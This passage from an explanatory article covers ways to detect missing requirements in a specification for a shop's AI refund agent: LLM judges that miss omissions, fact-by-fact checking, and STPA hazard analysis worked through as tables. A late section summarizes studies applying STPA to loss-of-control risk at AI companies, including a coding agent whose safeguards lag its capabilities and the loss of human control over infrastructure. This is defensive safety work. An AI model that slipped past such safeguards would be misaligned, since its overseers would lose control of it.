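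A reviewer that adds words to every key will recover some missing words by luck, so the researchers subtracted a false-alarm rate. If *D* is the share of seeded errors that the reviewer corrects, and *F* is how often it makes the same kind of edit to a correct key, then *D* − *F* estimates how much of the detection is not due to luck. They calculated this difference for GPT-5.1 on two tasks. In the first, the reviewer saw all 15 candidate words and a condition that anyone could check, such as containing a double letter. The second again asked for words with a given meaning.

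| Task and seeded error | *D* | *F* | *D* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable condition, wrong words added | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
| Checkable condition, correct words removed | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Given meaning, wrong words added | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Given meaning, correct words removed | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

On the first task, GPT-5.1 didn't have to think of any candidates, yet its net detection of omissions was so low that it could be due to chance. The negative figure on the second task probably exaggerates the problem, because the dictionary is incomplete. GPT-5.1 also wrongly deleted something from about two thirds of the correct keys, so a real review can lower recall rather than raise it.

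### Omissions in clinical notes

A specification's reviewer can often compare it with a source, such as meeting minutes or a returns policy. The closest experiment comes from medicine, where software now listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model that reads both the transcript and the note can detect when the note omits a fact, such as a drug allergy. The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools.

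The researchers built 500 pairs of notes from acted and scripted consultations. One note in each pair records the important facts from the transcript, and the other is a copy with a single error. In 298 pairs the copy omits a fact, and in 202 it contains an added or altered one. Models checked 98 doctors' notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so the researchers had models repair the notes before using them as the complete versions. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed the checks. The others failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

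Fox and colleagues then compared eight judge designs, made by combining three two-way choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged the note either once, or eight times with the answers combined. The judge was always GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

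The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower than the complete one, plus half the share of ties. Random guessing would get 0.5. For example, one design gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585. The table shows the results for the 495 pairs in the main evaluation. Its last two columns show how often each design flagged a note when it saw that note alone.

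| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
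| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge design did well on added or altered facts, with paired discrimination from 0.79 to 0.94, and poorly on omissions, from 0.50 to 0.63. These figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where nobody has the complete note for comparison. When judging single notes, the two designs that flagged many omissions also flagged about a third of the complete notes. The other six flagged notes with omissions about as often as complete ones.

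Changing the instructions helped little. The prompt for Composo's production judge included a statement that omissions are not errors, and deleting it didn't improve detection. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, with 12% false alarms under both wordings. Paired discrimination was still only 0.556. The gap between the two kinds of error also appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, although Gemini did better on single notes. With one scored question about support and completeness, Gemini detected about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

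### Checking one fact at a time

What helped was to replace the question "is anything missing?" with many questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works as follows:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
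3. A judge model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. Another model takes a second look at the facts marked absent and has to quote the note if it finds one there after all.
5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. The last step matters because an average over the facts hardly changes when one of 38 is missing. Complete notes scored 0.953 on average, compared with 0.929 for notes with an omission. In a smaller test, flagging notes by their average score detected 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% from the same verdicts, with the same false-alarm rate.

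The second version came from an automatic prompt optimizer, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring versions. In this version, the judge had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, all in a single response. Without reasoning, the judge flagged 23% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the complete ones. With a large reasoning budget, it could carry out the instruction, and it gave most complete notes exactly 10 out of 10. Flagging notes that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

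| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The pipeline would flag about 25 of those 100 and 24 complete notes, so about half of its flags would be right. The single prompt would flag 37 of the 100 and 56 complete notes. Before the check, 10% of notes have an omission. Among notes that pass, that falls to about 8% with the pipeline and 7% with the single prompt. A flag is worth following up, but a pass is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

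Both the list and the separate questions contributed to the improvement. On a set of 131 omission pairs, a plain judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Putting the pipeline's list of facts in its prompt raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which asked for a verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. Reasoning also helped the plain judge, which reached 0.670 with a large reasoning budget and no list, about the same as the single prompt. The eight designs would therefore probably score higher with reasoning than they do in the table. The researchers did not test whether the plain judge with reasoning would also support a usable rule for flagging notes.

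The test could favor the pipeline because the researchers built it in a similar way, with both starting by listing the facts in a transcript. But another checking method, with its own prompts and a different model for extracting facts, had similar paired discrimination, so the result doesn't depend only on shared prompts or models. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the researchers, and the sample was small.

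Neither version can detect a missing statement when the note gives the same fact in another place. In 57 pairs, the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact and left a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7%), which is close to its false-alarm rate. The fact was still in the note, but nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor who reads only one part of the note would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but did not test this.

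The error rates also changed when the researchers ran both versions on 261 real notes written by three commercial products. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission and 22% of those in which an earlier audit had found none. A single run of the other prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Real notes leave out more facts than the test notes, so some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt detected 32% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so anyone who adopts this method has to set the threshold on their own documents.

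The pipeline checks only whether facts from the source appear in the note. It doesn't check the note for unsupported statements, so it has to run alongside an ordinary judge. If applied to a specification, it would check for missing requirements but not invented ones.

### Applying the procedure to the refund agent

The manager can collect the returns policy, the list of tools that the agent can use, the payment provider's contract and the transcript of an interview with the cashier. A model that hasn't seen the draft lists every fact in these sources that might call for a rule, with a quotation for each. The manager then marks as critical any item whose neglect could cost somebody money or lock out a customer. Finally, a model goes through the items one by one and either quotes the rule in the draft that covers the item or reports that there is none. With R1 to R4 as the draft, part of the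 result might look like this:

| Item | Source | Grade | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days to ask for a refund | Returns policy | Critical | R1 and R3 |
| The agent can freeze an account | Tool list | Critical | None |
| Thieves ask for refunds to a second card | Interview with the cashier | Critical | None |
| The provider cannot credit a closed card | Contract | Critical | None |
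| Staff address customers by first name | Interview with the cashier | Peripheral | None |

The manager now has three gaps to consider, each with a source she can consult. She still has to decide what the new rules should be. For example, she might forbid the agent from freezing accounts, or allow it to do so only with her approval.

The reviewer should keep the individual answers instead of turning them into a coverage score. On a 40-item list, a missing rule on freezing accounts lowers the score by only 2.5 percentage points. She should also check where each quoted rule applies. If the draft says "refund only to the original card" in a section on gifts, a model may mark the item as covered even though ordinary refunds have no such rule.

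Grading the facts by importance also takes care. When Fox and colleagues tried a simple checking method with about 62 ungraded facts per consultation, it flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note records every fact. People and models can also disagree about which facts are critical. The physician reviewed ten facts that the pipeline's auditing model had graded as critical and at first agreed on only one, but agreed on six after considering the context. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to this physician rather than to the grading rules, because two clinicians who applied the rules to other findings leaned in opposite directions.

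A bigger difficulty is finding a source for the list. A transcript contains nearly everything that a clinical note should record, and a model can extract it reliably. On consultations that the researchers had scripted themselves, the extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. A specification often has no such source. If nobody interviews the cashier, the item about thieves never reaches the list, and the draft passes the check without a rule on strangers' cards. Item-by-item checking can find requirements that were lost between the sources and the draft, but not requirements that no source contains. Some items have to come from elsewhere, such as a hazard analysis of how the agent's actions could cause harm.

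### Human reviewers

People may not share the models' particular difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the other errors. They may have caught those omissions because they knew what such a message normally includes. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions.

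The cashier could bring similar knowledge to the refund rules. Before showing her the draft, the manager might ask her to list the rules she follows, as the pipeline does with the transcript, so that the draft doesn't influence her list. These experiments did not test this.

Giving a human reviewer a chatbot doesn't necessarily help. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 engineering students look for defects in the requirements for two video games, Arkanoid and Snake. In a crossover design, each student reviewed one document with ChatGPT and the other without. Each document had about 40 requirements, about half of them defective. The students detected defects less accurately with ChatGPT and didn't work significantly faster. They generally did better in the second session, but those who had started with ChatGPT improved less.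 All the students reviewed Arkanoid first and Snake second, so part of the improvement could come from the change of document.

The experiment covered nine types of defect: subjective language, optional parts, weak verbs, vague pronouns, the passive voice, negative phrases, contradictions, conflicting numbers and ambiguity. A reviewer can point to each of these in the text, and none is a missing requirement. The experiment is evidence against assuming that novices review better with a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot would help them notice omissions. Broccia and colleagues also used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are long out of date.

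In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (September 2026), Shefa, Salado and colleagues tested how well ten models, five generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, review requirements without human help. The requirements were for engineered systems and included 13 drawn at random from a NASA project for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Experts had assessed the same requirements against the quality criteria of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the points they had accepted. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones.

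Shefa and colleagues distinguish research on the quality of single requirements from research on whole sets. The requirement "refund the customer promptly" is incomplete because it gives no time limit, while a set is incomplete when an entire requirement is absent, like the rule on freezing accounts. A model that reports the first kind of gap may still overlook the second. Broccia and colleagues cite a study by Mahbub and colleagues in which GPT-4 was better at identifying incomplete requirements than ambiguous or inconsistent ones. This suggests GPT-4 could help repair the sentences in a draft, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have noticed an absent rule. The 13 NASA requirements couldn't fairly test this either, because the researchers had deliberately left out the rest of the set.

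In the benchmark, the models almost never noticed when a requirement was unnecessary or incorrect. A model might therefore leave the photograph rule in the rubric, because a shop could plausibly require a photograph of the receipt.

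## Using hazard analysis to find missing requirements

Even if refunds to strangers' cards don't appear in any source, the manager can list the losses the shop must avoid, such as paying out money it doesn't owe, and work out how each thing the agent can do might cause them. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis. The list of losses doesn't come from the draft, so the analysis can reveal requirements the draft omits.

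The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an omission of this kind in the software of the Mars Polar Lander. The program had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the landing. Engineers expected those sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The program treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. No part had broken, and a reader of the requirements would have had little reason to think about the legs unfolding. Someone who started from the possible loss of the spacecraft could have asked when shutting down the engines would be dangerous, and then what might cause the program to do it too early.

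### Starting from failures or deviations

Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works backward to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with "and" and "or" until only basic events remain, such as the failure of a single part. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for instrumentation and control systems in nuclear plants, gives the example of a tank with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. The supply fails only if both pumps fail, and each pump can fail in four ways, so 16 pairs of failures cause the event. The shop could use a tree to trace how the payment provider might pay the same refund twice. But the method gives no guidance on which events to analyze, so a manager who hasn't thought of refunds to strangers won't draw a tree for them.

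Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction: the analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and works out the consequences. At the shop, this would probably show that the draft has no rule for an outage of the order database. It would be less likely to reveal the missing rule about strangers' cards, because the database, the agent and the payment provider can all work normally while the money goes to a thief. FMEA also relies on the engineers to think of the ways a part can fail. Teikari notes that this is very difficult for software, whose failure modes are generally unknown.

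A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from the intended design. A team divides the system into sections and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow and pressure. Each combination, such as "reverse flow", describes a deviation, and the team looks for its causes and consequences. For refunds, combining "other than" with "recipient" would lead the team to consider the stranger's card, if they had listed the recipient as a parameter. But if the design has the agent pay whichever card the customer names, paying a stranger's card isn't a deviation. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, adds that studying one flow at a time can hide problems that arise only when several flows interact.

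A diagram in slides from INCOSE shows failures and unsafe situations as overlapping circles, since some failures harm nobody and some accidents happen without any failure. The slides present Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as the method for analyzing accidents without failures. Missing requirements often cause such accidents, because a program that follows an incomplete specification hasn't failed in the engineers' sense.

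### Losses, hazards and controllers

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens because the people and programs in charge of a process let it get into a dangerous state. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back.
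3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard when a controller gives or withholds them in a particular context.
4. Describe loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect.

A loss can involve anything that people with a stake in the system value, so it doesn't have to be an injury. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing those people, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. The refund agent's list might be short:

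- L1: The shop pays money it doesn't owe.
- L2: A customer loses money that belongs to her.
- L3: The shop loses an honest customer.

A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough surroundings, leads to a loss. The manager might list five, with the related losses in brackets:

- H1: Refund money goes to somebody who isn't entitled to it (L1, L2).
- H2: An entitled customer still has no refund seven days after asking (L2, L3).
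- H3: The shop has refunded more on an order than it owes (L1).
- H4: A customer can't use her own account (L3).
- H5: Somebody else can use a customer's account (L1, L2).

None of these hazards mentions a component or a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage, because naming one, such as a database failure, makes it easy to overlook others. Hazards should also be states that the designers can do something about. The shop can't stop a thief from stealing a password from a customer's home computer, but it can stop the thief from using the customer's account.

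An auditor can already turn each hazard into a broad requirement by stating its opposite. H1 becomes "refund money must go only to people who are entitled to it". A second requirement can cover what the shop must do if the hazard occurs anyway, for example "if a refund goes to the wrong person, the shop must detect this and try to recover the money". R1 to R3 include neither requirement.

In the second step, the manager draws the control structure. She is at the top because she sets the refund limit and approves refunds above it. The agent is below her and controls two processes, sending refunds through the payment provider and freezing or unfreezing accounts. Information comes back from the order database, the login records and the provider's confirmations. Each controller also has a process model, which is the information about the process that it uses to make decisions. The agent's model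 includes whether an order is verified and whether a refund has already gone out.

Leveson and Thomas report that drawing the diagram sometimes makes a flaw obvious. Here the agent chooses which card receives the money, but no arrow in the diagram shows it receiving information about who owns the card. The manager can notice this before analyzing any commands.

### Turning unsafe commands into requirements

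The third step goes through every control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give the command, although safety requires it.
- The controller gives the command in a context where it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last type applies only to commands that continue for some time, such as braking or an account freeze that lasts until somebody ends it. It doesn't apply to sending a refund, which happens at a single moment.

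Thomas's 2013 thesis divides every unsafe control action into a source, a type, a control action and a context. Thomas (2025) gives an example in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, where a car's computer (source) gives (type) the command to shift into park (control action) while the car is moving (context). The handbook adds a fifth part, a link to the hazard. The context is essential because nearly every command is safe in some situations. If a command were always unsafe, nobody would have built it into the system.

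Once these parts are in place, the analyst can turn the statement into a requirement almost mechanically, using the templates in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020). If withholding command Y is unsafe in situation D, the requirement is that controller X shall provide Y in D. If providing Y is unsafe in situation E, the requirement is that controller X shall not provide Y in E.

One unsafe control action is "the agent doesn't send a refund when the customer is entitled to one" (H2). Its opposite is the requirement "the agent must send a refund when the customer is entitled to one". R1 covers this for amounts within the limit but not for larger refunds that the manager has approved, so an agent that ignored her approval would break no rule.

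The next example is "the agent sends a refund to a card that doesn't belong to the person who paid" (H1). The requirement is that the agent must not do this, but no rule in the draft mentions cards. The card is a parameter of the command, like the amount. Leveson and Thomas recommend checking whether each parameter could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Checking the amount shows that the draft also lacks a rule against refunding more than the customer paid.

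A second refund after a timeout takes more care to describe. Suppose the agent sends a refund and the provider accepts it, but the confirmation doesn't arrive in time. The agent concludes that the attempt failed and sends the money again. The context should state what is actually true, so the unsafe control action is "the agent sends a refund when the provider has already accepted a full refund for the same order" (H3). Leveson and Thomas warn against using a false belief as the context, as in "when it wrongly believes that the first one failed", because a false belief is only one possible cause. A requirement based on the actual state also applies if an employee refunded the order by telephone the night before.

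The fourth case is an account freeze that lasts too long: "the agent keeps an account frozen after its owner has proved her identity" (H4). The requirement is to end the freeze within a set time, say an hour. If the shop's software has separate commands for freezing and unfreezing, the same problem is an unfreeze command that comes too late.

The table contains these four cases and eight others, and compares each requirement with the original draft, R1 to R3.

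| Type | Unsafe control action by the agent | Hazard | Requirement for the agent | In R1 to R3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Sends no refund for a verified, timely order within the limit | H2 | Refund such an order | Present (R1) |
| Not given | Sends no refund for a larger order that the manager has approved | H2 | Refund the order once she approves | Missing |
| Given | Sends a refund for an unverified order | H1 | Refuse | Present (R2) |
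| Given | Sends a refund for a request made after 30 days | H1 | Refuse | Present (R3) |
| Given | Sends a refund to a card that doesn't belong to the person who paid | H1 | Refund only to a card of the person who paid | Missing |
| Given | Sends a refund when the provider has already accepted a full one for the order | H3 | Send no second refund | Missing |
| Given | Sends more than the customer paid | H3 | Refund no more than she paid | Missing |
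| Too late | Sends a refund more than a day after a valid request | H2 | Send it within a day | Missing |
| Not given | Doesn't freeze an account that a thief is using | H5 | Freeze the account | Missing |
| Given | Freezes an account that only its owner is using | H4 | Leave the account open | Missing |
| Too long | Keeps an account frozen more than an hour after the owner has proved her identity | H4 | End the freeze within an hour | Missing |
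| Too short | Ends a freeze while the thief can still log in | H5 | Keep the freeze until the owner has a new password | Missing |

The draft contains three of the twelve requirements, all about whether to pay. The nine missing ones cover whom to pay, how much and when, and include all the requirements about freezing accounts.

The manager can't paste the nine missing rules into the draft as they are. The hour and the day are guesses until she confirms them. The two rules on when to freeze an account also depend on who is using it, which the agent can't see. It might see only a login from a new country, so the rules have to state what evidence is enough for a freeze. Requiring strong evidence would leave some thieves with access, while accepting weak evidence would lock out some customers on holiday. The analysis shows that the shop has to choose where to set the threshold, but it can't settle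 that choice.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command falls under one of them. Early applications of STPA used a narrower list. According to Thomas's thesis, "applied too long" was added only in 2011, after his more systematic procedure identified unsafe actions that nobody had found before. An analyst with the earlier list might have overlooked the freeze that lasts too long. Even with a complete list of types, the analyst still has to think of the contexts, which are much more numerous.

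### Where the contexts come from

Thomas's thesis makes the search for contexts more systematic by breaking each one into variables and values. His main example is a program that controls a train's doors. The variables include whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. A context table lists the combinations and records whether opening the doors would be hazardous in each. A second table does the same for keeping them closed.

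The tables also cover timing. When a train has stopped in an emergency, opening the doors is right, but opening them late is hazardous. If there is a fire while the train is moving, opening the doors and keeping them closed are both hazardous, because passengers could fall out or be trapped. Thomas suggests giving passengers a way into the next car and having the train brake. Both are requirements for other parts of the train that an engineer who looked only at the door program might have missed.

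Here is a context table for sending a refund. "Entitled" means that the order is verified and timely, and that the amount is within the limit or has the manager's approval. "Card" means the card the customer names.

| Customer entitled | Card belongs to the person who paid | Full refund already accepted | Hazardous to send? | Hazardous to withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes (H2) |
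| Yes | No | No | Yes (H1) | Yes (H2) |
| No | Either | No | Yes (H1) | No |
| Either | Either | Yes | Yes (H3) | No |

The eight combinations fit into four rows because some values make no difference. The second row is a conflict like the fire on the moving train. The customer is owed money, but she wants it on a card that isn't hers. If the agent sends it there, a thief may get it, and if the agent merely refuses, an honest customer doesn't get her refund. The shop needs a rule for this case, such as "offer a refund to the original card, and pass the request to a person if that card no longer works". The earlier table of R1 to R3 also had eight rows, but its conditions came from the rules, so it had no column for the card.

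Thomas takes the columns from the hazards instead. In one of his examples, a machine treats tumors with a beam of protons. The hazard is that the beam hits a part of the patient it must avoid, so the first two variables are the area the beam will hit and the areas it must avoid. He then breaks the first variable down into the patient's position and the beam's target, and the patient's position into the table's position and the patient's position on it. For the shop, H1 leads to the questions of who receives the money and who is entitled to it. The first question leads to the card and its holder, and the second to the person who paid.

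This method also makes requirements more precise. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle "too early". That phrase is too vague for an engineer to use, but "while the vehicle's thrusters are on" gives the arm's controller a condition it can check. The method also shows what information a controller needs. To follow the rules in the shop's table, the agent has to know whether the card belongs to the person who paid, so the shop must either give it that information or not let it choose the card.

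Each row can also become a test. In *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015) convert the hazardous rows into logical statements, build a model of how the software should behave, and use tools to generate test cases from it. When there are too many combinations, they use an algorithm to select a smaller set. The manager could write at least one test conversation by hand for each of the four rows. For the second row, a customer with a valid claim would ask for the money on her brother's card, and the rubric would require the agent to offer the original card.

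### Why a correct rule might not be enough

The fourth step is to look for reasons each unsafe control action might happen. Leveson and Thomas group these reasons into failures of the controller itself, a flawed decision procedure, unsafe commands from another controller, and a process model that doesn't match reality. They trace a wrong process model to information that is false, late, misinterpreted or missing.

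The agent sends a second refund after a timeout because the confirmation of the first is late, which makes its process model wrong. The rule "send no second refund" doesn't help an agent that has no record of the first. Tracing the cause leads to a more useful requirement: "if no confirmation arrives, ask the provider for the status of the refund before sending another". The manager could also require every refund order to carry a reference number, so that the provider can reject a duplicate.

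A freeze could last too long if customers prove their identity to an employee by telephone and the employee notes this in a file that the agent can't read. Rewording the agent's instructions wouldn't fix this, because the agent would still lack the information it needs to end the freeze. The shop could give the agent access to the file, or make every freeze expire after a day unless a person renews it.

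Some scenarios involve no unsafe control action. If the customer has closed her card, H2 occurs even though the agent sends the right refund on time. The specification should therefore require someone to check that the money has arrived and to contact the customer if it hasn't.

These scenarios add several requirements to the nine that were missing. Analysts have had less guidance for this step than for the third, where every statement has the same parts. In his 2025 slides, Thomas proposes a similar formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps.

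### Comparisons between the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons with older methods, STPA always identified every cause the older methods did, and many more. They add that it takes much less time and money. But Leveson invented the method and Thomas extended it, and the evidence they cite is mainly presentations at their own workshops.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) report a more independent test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Each group applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a different system each time: the doors of a train, the anti-lock brakes of a car and a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The groups rotated so that each technique was used once on each system. The students had two hours of training for each technique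 and two hours for each analysis, after which the group combined its findings into one list of software safety requirements.

The researchers measured each technique's recall, which they define as the share of all reported requirements that came from that technique. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as a missing input or a wrong output, and measured the share of types each technique covered. The table shows averages over the three systems.

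| Technique | Share of reported requirements | Share of types covered | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 |

STPA produced significantly more requirements than either fault trees (*p* = 0.001) or FMEA (*p* = 0.021). It also took significantly longer, which contradicts the handbook's claim about the effort required, at least for beginners. It still produced slightly more requirements per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more requirements with extra time. The students rated the three techniques about equally easy to use.

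The first column gives each technique's share of the requirements produced, which isn't recall in the usual sense. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so it seems that either the researchers counted a requirement once for each technique that produced it, or no two techniques produced the same one. If they did count duplicates, three techniques that each found every real requirement would have scored 33% apiece. Invented requirements also raise a technique's share. With one list per group and system, each average rests on only three lists. The experiment is fair evidence that STPA leads beginners to write more requirements, and more kinds of them, but it doesn't show how many real ones they missed.

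Teikari describes several industrial comparisons of STPA with other methods. The Japanese space agency and MIT applied STPA to an uncrewed vehicle that carries cargo to the International Space Station. They identified every cause in the existing fault trees, as well as others involving delayed commands and delayed feedback. At the Darlington nuclear plant, an analyst named Song applied STPA to a shutdown system that engineers had already examined with FMEA. Song found more hazards and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

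In the comparison most relevant to omissions, the Electric Power Research Institute had analysts apply several methods to a real reactor design without telling them about an accident at a plant of that design. Only STPA led to a scenario that matched the accident. This resembles a test with a seeded omission, but it involved only one accident, and Teikari takes the account from an introductory text on STPA. He concluded in 2014 that experience with STPA was very positive, but that few people outside Leveson's circle had reported using it.

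### What the analyst has to supply

The worked example was thorough about refunds and freezes because the manager had listed losses of money and customers, but she hadn't listed a loss of privacy. Suppose a man asks the agent where his former wife's latest order is going, and the agent gives him her new address. None of the five hazards covers this, and "answer a question" isn't a control action in the diagram, so the analysis could be completed in full and still produce no rule against it.

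According to Leveson and Thomas, if an analyst thinks of an unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard is probably missing and the analyst should revise the list. This check works only if someone thinks of the action. Asking each group what it values is likely to help more, since a customer would probably mention her privacy even if she had never thought about refund agents.

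Thomas similarly admits that context tables depend on the analyst identifying the relevant variables, such as the card. Neither STPA nor any of the older methods can guarantee that a specification is complete. But the record of an STPA analysis is easier to question than a bare list of rules. A colleague can read three losses and five hazards in a few minutes and ask why none of them covers privacy.

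The analysis can also produce invented requirements. STPA considers the worst case regardless of how likely it is, so almost any command can look dangerous in some context. An analyst might write "the agent sends a refund before the returned goods arrive" and turn it into a rule, even though this shop always refunds first to keep its customers happy. Because each requirement is linked to a hazard and a loss, the manager can see which loss the rule prevents and decide whether the shop already accepts that risk. She can also rank requirements by how serious the losses are, which a count of missing rules doesn't allow.

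The analysis takes time. Two commands produced twelve unsafe control actions, and an agent with 30 tools might produce several hundred. Teikari rates the expertise required as high for STPA and medium for FMEA and HAZOP, but he puts the minimum team at one person for STPA and four for the other two. Thomas calls his tables "brute-force" and time-consuming when there are many variables, and proposes software that generates parts of them. Analysts can also start with broad commands and add detail only where a serious loss is possible. For example, the manager might study refunds and freezes closely and spend little time on the wording of greetings.

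### Hazards and constraints for AI developers

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI systems and the organizations around them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They built the example from public documents and assumed the company already had safeguards such as monitoring, human code review and restricted environments. They identified eight hazards and six losses. The losses included the theft of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

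One of these hazards is that safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Reversing it gives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. A second constraint covers how the company must respond if they fall short. A test of the model alone could miss this hazard because the model's capabilities or autonomy can change separately from the safeguards. For example, somebody might give the model more autonomy than the safeguards were designed for, even though it behaves exactly as it did in testing.

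Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method for finding missing controllers and responsibilities in early descriptions of a system. They applied it to published safety frameworks and related material, and recorded about 50 points to check. For example, the documents name somebody who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may reduce it. This resembles the shop's power to freeze accounts without a rule for unfreezing them. The gap may exist only in the published documents, since a company can assign such a role without announcing it.

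They acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would probably identify different control structures and hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which still depend on an analyst's judgments but make them open to inspection. A developer that wants fewer omissions could have two teams work separately and compare their lists.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) focused on the fourth step. They wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes in each part of a control loop, and tried them on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple system in operation, but don't yet fully address systems that have several AI agents, modify their own training, or divide control between people and AI.

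Both projects identified specific hazards, causes or constraints that a developer could compare with its own specification, but neither measured how many of a real system's requirements the analysis would recover. The evidence on that question still comes from work on trains, reactors and spacecraft.

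## Hazard analysis carried out by models

The manager's twelve unsafe control actions came from only two commands. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. That much work is a reason to use a language model, but the analysis is meant to find what a model left out of the draft. A model that left strangers' cards out of the rules it wrote may also miss them during the analysis.

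STPA might help a model anyway, because it replaces one open question with many narrow ones. Models that checked clinical notes detected more omissions when they looked for one fact at a time. However, the transcript contained those facts, whereas a model doing a hazard analysis has to come up with the dangerous situations itself.

### The first experiments

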